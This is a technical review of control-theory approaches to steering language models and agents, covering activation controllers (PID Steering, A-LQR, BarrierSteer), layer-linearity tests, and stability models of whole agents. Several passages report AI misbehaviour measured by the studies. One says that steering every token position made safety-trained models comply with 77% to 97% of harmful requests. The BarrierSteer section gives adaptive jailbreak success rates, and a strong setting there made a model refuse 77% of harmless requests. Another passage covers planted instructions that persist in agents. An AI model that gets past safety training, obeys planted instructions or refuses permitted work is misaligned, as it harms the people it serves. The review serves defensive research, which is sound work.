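PID Steering uses feedback only before the model is in use. It computes its errors from the training prompts, then adds the resulting vectors to every run. An agent that was already going to wash the mug would get the same vectors as one that wasn't. Skifstad and colleagues therefore call the method effectively open-loop, which in control theory means that it acts without measuring the system it controls.

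### Planning the correction across layers

A proportional controller reacts to the error at one layer without accounting for how later layers will amplify or shrink the correction. Skifstad and colleagues' Activation-LQR (A-LQR) accounts for this by using the linear quadratic regulator, a method from 1960 for steering a linear system while minimizing a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control inputs.

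The method first needs a linear model of each layer. For the reference run, it takes the average activations of the prompts with the wanted property, z̄(k), and computes the layer's Jacobian A(k) there. Small deviations δz from the reference run then follow

δz(k+1) ≈ A(k)δz(k) + u(k)

The developer chooses two kinds of cost matrix. Q sets the price of a deviation from the target, and R sets the price of intervening. The controller minimises

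J = δz(T)ᵀQ_T δz(T) + Σ [δz(k)ᵀQ δz(k) + u(k)ᵀR u(k)]

where T is the last layer and Q_T is the price of an error there. The solution works backwards. S(k) is a matrix that gives the cost still to come from a deviation at layer k. It starts at S(T) = Q_T, and for each earlier layer

K(k) = (S(k+1) + R)⁻¹ S(k+1) A(k)

S(k) = A(k)ᵀ [S(k+1) − S(k+1)(S(k+1) + R)⁻¹ S(k+1)] A(k) + Q

The matrix K(k) is the gain, which turns a deviation into a correction. In one dimension, with A, Q, Q_T and R all equal to 1, the last gain is 1/2, the one before it is 0.60 and the one before that is 0.62. The earlier gains are larger because an error left uncorrected there adds to the penalty at every later layer. Raising R to 9 penalizes intervention more heavily and lowers the same three gains to 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22.

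All of this happens once, before the model is in use. During a run, the controller reads the feature from the activation that actually occurs and adds

u(k) = (β*(k) − v(k) · z(k)) K(k)v(k)

The target β*(k) is a chosen strength λ times the length of the difference vector at that layer, because typical activation sizes vary from layer to layer. If the reading is already on target, the controller adds nothing.

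Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on the tracking error that adds up the initial deviation, the mismatch between the reference run and the real layers, and a curvature term that grows with the square of the deviation. If the controlled layers shrink deviations fast enough, the bound shrinks too. However, the proof assumes a controller that corrects the full difference from the reference run. The controller above corrects only the feature reading, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. The measured errors did stay below the bound in ten runs on Gemma-2-2B, though the bound's curvature constants were estimated from sampled runs. With adversarial prompts, the bound became looser but the tracking stayed stable.

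### Results and side effects

Skifstad and colleagues compared A-LQR with seven other methods. One was their own PID controller, S-PID, which uses the same live feature reading as A-LQR but no model of the layers. The table gives the share of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts. For this comparison, they used a separate model, Mistral 7B, to measure the perplexity of the steered model's text.

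| Model | Toxic, no steering | Toxic, S-PID | Toxic, A-LQR | Perplexity, no steering → A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.80% | 0.18% | 8.95 → 12.26 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 8.96 → 22.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 6.74 → 8.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.60% | 0.12% | 8.30 → 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% | 8.61 → 8.83 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64% | 2.32% | 1.12% | 7.65 → 7.89 |

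The paper's text reports a reduction of about 30 to over 50 times, but in this table it ranges from 5 times for the largest model to 43 times for Llama-3-8B. Fluency fell most in the smaller models, and the output of Qwen-2.5-3B became much less natural.

A second experiment, which used only highly toxic openings, varied the target strength. S-PID did better at low strengths, but at high strengths it tended to produce more repetitive text than A-LQR. The ranking also depends on the model. On Gemma-2-2B, S-PID at a middle setting reduced toxicity to 0.4% with 58% of word pairs distinct, while A-LQR at its strongest setting reached 1.0% with 56%. Much of the improvement over older methods may therefore come from measuring the feature as the model runs, not from planning across layers.

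Results are also hard to compare between papers. Skifstad and colleagues reran PID Steering and measured 0.86% toxicity on Gemma-2-2B, while Nguyen and colleagues had reported 0.51%. On Qwen-2.5-14B, Skifstad and colleagues found no improvement over the unsteered model.

The main score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. A-LQR raised it from 53 to 76 for Qwen-2.5-14B and from 55 to 85 for the 32-billion-parameter version, but both models' MMLU scores fell by about seven points. The steering directions came from the multiple-choice version of the same benchmark, so the gains probably overstate the effect on unfamiliar questions.

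The controller can also steer two features at once. When Skifstad and colleagues steered stories towards both football and church, raising the strength from 0.5 to 2.5 increased the share mentioning football from 14% to 90% and the share mentioning church from 2% to 62%. Feedback steering can be used for harm too, since a version that steers every token position instead of only the last made safety-trained models comply with 77% to 97% of harmful requests.

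### How linear the layers are

A-LQR reuses one Jacobian per layer for every prompt, which works only if a layer responds similarly to different activations. Skifstad and colleagues tested this by computing 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and comparing their strongest directions on a scale from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers, which is well above the similarity of random matrices but far too low to show that the Jacobians are interchangeable.

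Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, test linearity in a different way. Their starting point is the Koopman operator, which describes a system through functions of its state. If F moves the state x forward by one step, the operator K turns any function g into

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

K is linear even if F isn't, because applying K to a sum of two functions gives the sum of the results. But K acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions, so Kayal and Dashti approximate it with an ordinary matrix, chosen by least squares to map each layer's activation to the next layer's. For each MMLU subject, they fit one matrix to all the layers together, using 100 questions.

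For Qwen2.5-3B, the average error was 18% of the length of the vector being predicted. The matrix explained about 0.99 of the variance in the middle layers, and Kayal and Dashti found a similar pattern in all seven Qwen and Llama models they tested, which had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The ends of the network were different:

| Transition in Qwen2.5-3B | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Token embedding to first layer's output | −0.04 |
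| Next layer | 0.35 |
| Next layer | 0.48 |
| Layers in the middle | About 0.99 |
| Final layer | 0.73 |

A negative value means that the prediction was worse than predicting a vector of zeros.

The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and most of the vector carries over. On five of the subjects, predicting no change gave an average error of 24.5%, compared with 19.0% for the fitted matrix. This carryover may also explain why the two studies seem to disagree about the middle layers, which were the easiest to predict but had the least similar Jacobians. A prediction can be accurate because most of the vector stays the same, even if the part the layer adds depends heavily on the prompt.

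Control depends on that smaller part. Kayal and Dashti predicted activations that the model produced by itself, and did not test whether the matrix would predict the response to added vectors. A-LQR's results are more direct evidence that a linear model is good enough for small corrections, at least over the layers of one token.

### From one layer to many agent steps

A planner's errors can accumulate because it has to start each prediction from the previous one, whereas Kayal and Dashti start every prediction from the true activation. Suppose each layer's prediction is off by 10% of the vector's length, in an unrelated direction each time, and later layers neither amplify nor shrink the error. After 30 layers the prediction would be off by about 55%, or by 300% if the errors all pointed the same way. Even the short mug task takes thousands of layer updates, but neither Kayal and Dashti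 nor Skifstad and colleagues tested predictions over more than one token.

Chaining the layers of one token to those of the next is also harder than chaining more layers within a token. Every new token begins with the embedding step, which the fitted matrix predicted worst. The new embedding depends on which token the model picked, and that choice isn't a smooth function of the activations. If "white" has a probability of 0.51 and "blue" 0.49, a tiny prediction error can reverse their order, so that the agent's command names the other mug. A-LQR's state also leaves out the keys and values of earlier tokens, which the model needs for the rest of the action.

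A matrix fitted to the layers also cannot predict what the environment will return, such as the news that the white mug has broken in the sink. The controller reads a feature such as toxicity again at every layer of every token, so it can correct the reading and control the feature accurately without predicting the text or where the agent will be ten steps later.

### Keeping activations inside a learned region

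Sometimes the aim is to avoid an unsafe region rather than to reach a target. Control engineers use barrier functions for this. A barrier function b(h) is positive where a state h is safe and negative where it is unsafe, and the controller intervenes only when the state would otherwise approach the boundary too fast or cross it. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces BarrierSteer, which applies this idea to one layer's activations as the model generates text, treating each token as one time step.

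The barriers are small neural networks. To train them, Tran and colleagues collect a model's responses to harmful requests, label each response as safe or unsafe, and record the hidden state h at every token. At run time, the method compares the present hidden state h(t) with the previous one. It treats the model's own move, h(t) − h(t−1), as the preferred input and looks for the closest input u that satisfies

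∇b(h(t)) · u + αb(h(t)) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇b points in the direction in which the barrier reading rises fastest, and α sets the strength of the correction. The new hidden state is h(t−1) + u. With one barrier, a single formula gives u. If the model's own move satisfies the condition, u is that move. Otherwise, the method adds just enough of the gradient to that move to meet the condition.

Suppose the barrier reading was 0.3 at the previous token and would be −0.2 at the current one without intervention. If the gradient is constant and α is 0.01, the paper's default, the reading must rise by at least 0.002, so the method moves it to 0.302. If the reading was already −0.2 and would fall to −0.3, the method moves it only to −0.197, whereas α = 1 would move it to 0.1. The default is therefore good at keeping a positive reading from turning negative, but slow to bring a negative reading back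 above zero.

Several barriers can work together. Tran and colleagues combine them into

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ e^(−κb_i(h))

where κ controls the smoothness. B is never larger than the smallest b_i, so if B is positive, every barrier is too. They trained 14 barriers for Qwen2-1.5B, one for each category of harm, and tested them on requests from all 14. The share of harmful responses was 22.8% without steering, 4.7% on average with one barrier, and 0.9% with all of them combined. With linear barriers in place of neural networks, the combined figure was 2.9%.

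The guarantee has two conditions. First, the hidden state must move as the simple model assumes over one token. A state inside the learned region then stays inside, and a state outside moves back towards it. Second, the learned region must match what people mean by safe, which Tran and colleagues acknowledge the theorem can't establish. If the network mistakes a harmful state for a safe one, the model can write harmful text even though the method satisfies every equation. If the network mistakes a harmless state for an unsafe one, the method steers the model away from a good answer. Such mistakes are likely because every token of an unsafe response gets the label "unsafe", including a harmless opening such as "Here is".

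Attacks that adapt to the defence show how much this can matter. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded for nine standard methods, which Tran and colleagues also used to build the training data, and for an adaptive attack that they kept out of training.

| Model | Standard attacks, before → after | Adaptive attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% |
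| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% |

Gemma-2-9B's perfect score on the standard attacks was a poor predictor of its performance on the adaptive attack, where results also varied greatly between training runs.

Stronger correction reduces these failures but makes the model less useful. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 on Qwen2-1.5B cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%. But the model then refused 77% of harmless requests, up from 29%, and its MMLU score fell from 56 to 38.

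Tran and colleagues say the model keeps its abilities at the default setting. Most of their results support this, but Qwen2-1.5B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Three other steering methods lowered it to between 12% and 13%, and weakening BarrierSteer tenfold didn't restore it. The drop may come from how the test applied steering to this model rather than from the barriers.

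### What makes the computation affordable

A vector of 4,096 numbers is easy to handle, but the Jacobian that describes its dynamics at one layer has 4,096², or about 16.8 million, entries. Multiplying two such matrices takes 4,096³, or about 6.9 × 10¹⁰, multiplications, and solving for the gains requires several of these products at every layer. Even one product in each of 32 layers takes about 275 times as many multiplications as an 8-billion-parameter model needs to generate a token, so recomputing the gains for every token is impractical.

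Including the whole context would be far worse. The activations of 50,000 tokens at one layer make up a vector of about 205 million numbers, and its Jacobian would have some 4 × 10¹⁶ entries. All three methods avoid matrices of this size, at a price:

| Method | Simplification | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| PID Steering | Uses the average error over training prompts | How the present run differs from the average |
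| A-LQR | Reads one feature, reuses one matrix per layer, and plans for one token at a time | Side effects on other features, changes in how a layer responds, and effects on later tokens |
| BarrierSteer | Assumes the controller can move the hidden state directly in any direction | How the later layers turn the new hidden state into text |

Reading a single feature saves the most computation, reducing the measurement to 4,096 multiplications per layer, but the controller can't detect whether a push towards "wash before placing" also weakens the direction for "use the blue one only if there is no other". Ignoring later tokens limits the plan to one step per layer. A-LQR can make the word "wash" more likely at the current token, but it can't plan a push that gives a worse reading at this token and a better command ten tokens later.

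With these simplifications, steering is practical at run time. A-LQR slowed Llama-3-8B from 47 to 34 tokens per second on a consumer graphics card, and its gain matrices took up about 2 GB. Much of this overhead looks avoidable when the feature is fixed, because the controller uses each matrix only in the product K(k)v(k). A developer could compute that product in advance and store 4,096 numbers per layer instead of 16.8 million. BarrierSteer's formula added 2.4 milliseconds to each token it corrected on Qwen2-1.5B, while an earlier method that searches for the correction step by step took 140 to 191 milliseconds.

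## Control models of the whole agent

Layer-by-layer controllers act within the computation of one token. An agent's success at a task, such as bringing a clean mug to the desk, also depends on the house, the agent's notes, and its current tool and goal. Some researchers combine all of these into one state and look for conditions under which the whole system converges to the intended outcome.

### A state with six parts

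Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, join an agent and the physical system it controls into a single state:

ξ = (x, m, θ, σ, c, ζ)

| Part | Meaning | Possible content in the mug task |
|---|---|---|
| x | External system | Where the mugs are and whether they are clean |
| m | Memory | Notes on the places searched |
| θ | Adjustable parameters | How firmly the robot grips |
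| σ | Active mode or strategy | Carrying, not searching |
| c | Workflow | Whether a checking step runs before each action |
| ζ | Goal | A clean mug on the desk, the blue one only if there is no other |

Most of the equations in control models of the whole agent describe continuous change, so they are better suited to modeling a robot's grip than a written note. The models take tool results and messages from people as inputs, and tool results may arrive late.

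They define agency as the authority to change θ, σ, c or ζ while the system is running. An ordinary thermostat works by itself but has no agency in this sense, because its rule never changes. They distinguish five levels, each of which includes the powers of the levels below it:

| Level | What the agent can change | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Fixed |
| 2 | Its memory and parameters | Time-varying |
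| 3 | Its tool or strategy, from a fixed list | Switched |
| 4 | How its components are connected | Hybrid, with jumps between structures |
| 5 | Its goals and the design of its controller | Hybrid, with a design that also evolves |

A coding agent that chooses its next tool from a list is at level 3, even if its weights never change.

### Lyapunov functions and the stability budget

Control engineers often prove that a system settles by finding a Lyapunov function. This is a number V, computed from the state, that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system runs. If each step halves the error x, then V = x² is a Lyapunov function. Starting from x = 4, V takes the values 16, 4, 1 and 0.25. The proof covers every starting point, so engineers don't have to simulate each one, but the proof requires knowing the rule that produces the next state.

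Eslami and Yu assume that each mode has such a function, and that V falls at a rate of at least γ while the parameters and goal stay fixed. Each freedom the agent has uses up some of this rate, and their theorem requires that

γ > L_θρ + L_dη + βτ̄ + (ln ν_σ)/τ_σ + (ln ν_c)/τ_c

The agent's parameters change at a speed of at most ρ and its goal at most η, and L_θ and L_d convert these speeds into effects on V. The longest total delay is τ̄, and β is the penalty per second of delay. A mode change can multiply V by up to ν_σ, and these changes are on average at least τ_σ seconds apart. The last term accounts for workflow changes in the same way.

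Suppose a switch can multiply V by 2.2, and V then decays at a rate of 0.609 per second. V takes 1.3 seconds to return to its value before the switch. An agent that switches more often than that could keep increasing V, even if every mode is stable by itself.

If the inequality holds, the theorem implies that the external system, the memory, the parameters and the goal all converge to the origin of the chosen coordinates. A designer can put the origin at the finished task, but the memory must still converge to the same content whatever happened during the run, which is an odd requirement for a memory. An agent that found the mug in cabinet 1 and an agent that found cabinet 1 empty would end with the same notes.

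The assumptions also conflict. One requires V to be at least some multiple of the squared distance of the whole state, including the parameters and the goal, from the origin. Another requires V to decay to zero even if the parameters and goal stay fixed away from the origin, but the first keeps V above zero in that case. If both apply to every state, they can hold only when the parameters and goal are already at the origin. A narrower theorem in the same paper avoids this conflict because its V measures only the external system. It covers parameter changes and switching, and concludes that x converges while θ stays bounded.

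Eslami and Yu illustrate the budget with a linear system of two variables and no language model:

| | Stable run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate γ | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Used by parameter changes | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Used by delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Used by switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Left over | 0.217 | −4.662 |

The paper calls the sign of the remainder a reliable early warning of instability, but two runs so far apart are little evidence for that. A negative remainder doesn't prove instability either, because the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. In this example β is 2.5, so a delay of 0.24 seconds would use up the whole budget, and one LLM call can easily take longer. A slower physical system could tolerate a longer delay.

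The paper acknowledges that the bounds may be hard to verify for complex decision processes such as language models. The same difficulty affects its proposed remedy for rapid switching, which is to change mode only when a decision score passes a threshold by some margin. The proof assumes that the score changes at a limited speed. But an LLM's preference can reverse after one observation, such as "the white mug has broken", and in that case the agent should change its plan at once.

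### Treating the model's error as a disturbance

Other researchers model the agent without modelling the LLM's internals. They treat the LLM's mistakes as a disturbance, control only its context, or measure how often the agent moves from one state to another. Only the disturbance approach has a guarantee, which comes from a conventional controller.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems in which an LLM supervises a fast controller. Every few seconds or minutes, the LLM chooses settings such as a target temperature. The controller acts many times a second, and keeps the old settings if a call to the LLM fails. Du and Chan write the settings as

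θ = θ* + δ

where θ* is the ideal choice and δ is the LLM's error. If the controller's output changes by at most L times the size of δ, a small error causes a small disturbance. A system is input-to-state stable if bounded disturbances can push it only a bounded distance from its target. For example, if x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + d and d never exceeds 0.1 in either direction, x ends up within 0.2 of zero.

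Control engineers have methods for handling delays, lost messages and rounded measurements, which correspond to an LLM's slow replies, failed calls and numbers written as tokens. Hallucinations are harder to handle, and Du and Chan say that the error "is not yet a bounded disturbance". They call their stability result a design template, not a theorem.

Their formula limits only the probability of a large error. If each call independently had a 1% chance of exceeding the limit, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of 200 calls exceeded it. Some errors also have no natural size, such as when an LLM chooses the blue mug instead of the white one, so the step from a small δ to a small disturbance doesn't apply to them.

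The guarantee therefore has to come from the inner controller, or from a safety filter that corrects dangerous commands before they reach the machine. A filter can stop a robot arm from hitting the shelf, but it won't detect that the arm is carrying the wrong mug unless someone has built in that rule. In the survey, assurance is strongest when an LLM writes control code in advance and conventional tools verify it, and weakest when a model issues motor commands itself.

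### Controlling what enters the context

*Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (Paul, 2026) leaves the LLM's weights fixed and controls what it reads. An outer program picks one of 729 configurations of prompt style, retrieval, memory, planning, verification and number of steps. The program's reward rises with task success and falls with tokens, delay and unsupported claims, so over many tasks it can learn which configurations work best. Its selection formulas depend on features of the task but not on the history, so it wouldn't react if something changed partway through a task.

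In this paper, a controller is stable if its average reward over a recent window is not much lower than in the window before. This is far weaker than Lyapunov stability. A controller that fails every task gets a constant reward, so it counts as stable.

Paul argues informally that expected reward should not fall once the program has tried every configuration. In four runs of 60 tasks each with Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted trend was slightly downward in three and slightly upward in one. Sixty tasks are too few to try all 729 configurations, so the runs don't test the argument. They do suggest that the method needs more trials than many developers could run. Paul reports that in a companion study, the method had still not caught up with a fixed prompt optimised in advance after 300 tasks.

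The program's confidence was no more useful. Paul defined it as the probability of choosing the selected configuration. It averaged 0.0014, or about 1/729, even though the agent succeeded on about 61% of tasks. Calling a human whenever confidence was low would have meant calling one nearly every time.

Paul says the method has no formal guarantee, and contrasts it with another system from 2026 that has a machine-checked Lyapunov proof. According to Paul, that system only chooses which deterministic tool to run next from a finite list, so its designers know the transition rule needed for such a proof.

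### Counting transitions between states

*Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as everything the agent retains from one step to the next. It treats each use of the LLM as a random move from a state f to a state g, and estimates the move's probability, P(g | f), by sampling many times from f.

They test for detailed balance, a property of physical systems in equilibrium. It means that in the long run, moves from f to g are as frequent as moves from g to f. Each state then has a potential V, and

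ln [P(g | f) / P(f | g)] = V(f) − V(g)

In one task, the model receives a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, and must produce another such word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from PERSONAL to ATTITUDE in all 3,500 samples, but from ATTITUDE to PERSONAL in only 31 of 3,542. The natural logarithm of the ratio between these two frequencies is 4.7, so PERSONAL lies 4.7 above ATTITUDE.

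Song and colleagues started this model from 100 different words, and it reached ATTITUDE within ten steps from 89 of them. This is better evidence of an attractor than a single path settling in embedding space. But about 98% of the samples from ATTITUDE failed, because the model either repeated the word or gave one with the wrong total.

The table shows the correlation between the two sides of the equation after fitting V. The last column shows this correlation after redrawing the destinations of all moves at random and fitting V again.

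| Agent's task | Pairs of states | Correlation | After randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a formula to data | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Letters add up to 100 (GPT-5 Nano) | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Five-letter words starting with S | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Digits add up to 15 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Letter total divisible by 10 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Meaningless number strings (GPT-5 Nano) | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
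| Meaningless number strings (Qwen2.5) | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

The formula-fitting result is strong, but two of the others use very few pairs. For the five-letter words, the score of 0.58 is clearly below the 0.88 or so that a system with exact detailed balance would have scored with the same amount of data. The correlations use only pairs with moves in both directions. The formula-fitting agent had nearly 19,000 other pairs with moves in only one direction. Most of these were consistent with detailed balance, but many had only a single observed move, which is a weak test.

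Song and colleagues point out that V would be a Lyapunov function if no move raised it. They fitted an explicit formula for V to the formula-fitting agent and checked 9,769 moves with a probability above 5%. V fell in 69.56% of them and rose in 25.83%, so it is not a Lyapunov function and doesn't guarantee stability. A low V means only that the agent tends to move to that state, and the formulas the agent favoured didn't necessarily fit the data better.

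The measurements do suggest a control input. If a program accepts a new state only when two independent samples agree on it, every transition probability is squared, so a move that was three times as likely as its reverse becomes nine times as likely. A designer can strengthen the agent's tendencies this way without changing its weights, but the bad tendencies get stronger too.

The equation can't describe a step that never reverses, because the ratio is then infinite. Many agents take such steps, such as sending emails or deleting files. Song and colleagues warn that their picture may be meaningless for agents that make many tool calls and interact heavily with an environment. The states they measured were single words, numbers or formulas, which are short enough to recur. A full transcript almost never recurs, so a developer would have to restart the agent from each one to measure anything.

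### Why a formula for a "semantic state" proves nothing

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, studies planted preferences and instructions that stay active in an agent. An appendix describes the agent by a vector x of its beliefs, preferences and habits, and proposes the candidate Lyapunov function V(x) = ‖x − x*‖², where x* is a hypothetical contaminated state. If, on average,

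V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) < −αV(x(t)) + β

then, under further conditions, the agent would settle at a distance of roughly √(β/α) from x*. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.02, that distance is 0.2.

No experiment supplies these values. Wang says the true state space and transition rule are inaccessible, so nobody can check the inequality, and calls the control model an interpretation, not a derivation. Wang also notes that planted personas faded on two of the three models tested, so the control model can't describe every kind of contamination.

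V can meet the conditions for a Lyapunov function without measuring the agent's progress on its task. If an agent keeps its full history, the free space in its context window falls with every token and reaches zero when the window is full. Free space is therefore a valid Lyapunov function for filling the window, but it falls just as steadily when the agent keeps opening the same cabinet. For any recorded run, a designer could also set V to the number of steps left in the recording, which would fall to zero even if the agent had put the dirty mug on the desk.

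A useful V must reach zero only when the task is done, and it must decrease on runs other than those used to choose it. Replacing x with an embedding makes V computable, but two histories with the same embedding can continue differently, so V might decrease after one and increase after the other.

### What a running agent could supply

| Quantity | How to estimate it | Suitable state |
|---|---|---|
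| Delays and time between tool changes | Timestamps in the log | Any |
| Average progress per step | Count unmet goals before and after each action | Form with fields, or memory graph |
| Transition probabilities | Restore a state and run one step many times | Form with few possible values |
| Error in the LLM's settings | Compare them with settings known to be good | Numerical fields |

In the mug task, a form might record five locations, three options for what the agent holds (nothing, the white mug or the blue one), and three conditions for the white mug (dirty, clean or broken). That makes 45 states, and sampling each 100 times would take 4,500 single steps, which is manageable in a simulator. Recording whether the agent has searched each of ten cabinets multiplies the number of states by 1,024 and raises the number of steps to 4.6 million. Leaving the cabinets out keeps the experiment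 small, but the agent's next action may depend on which ones it has searched, so the measured probabilities would mix situations that call for different actions.

These estimates are averages over the sampled states, but the stability theorem requires worst-case bounds for γ, β and the L and ν terms. Logs contain no data on how the agent would behave in states it never reached.

A designer can, however, impose some of the other quantities instead of estimating them. A timeout limits the delay, and the surrounding program can refuse to change tools too often, at the risk of blocking a change the agent needs. Keeping the parameters, the goal and the workflow fixed removes three terms from Eslami and Yu's budget, which leaves

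γ > βτ̄ + (ln ν_σ)/τ_σ

The program sets τ̄ and τ_σ. The other three values depend on how the model and the house respond to each other, and on finding a V that measures progress.
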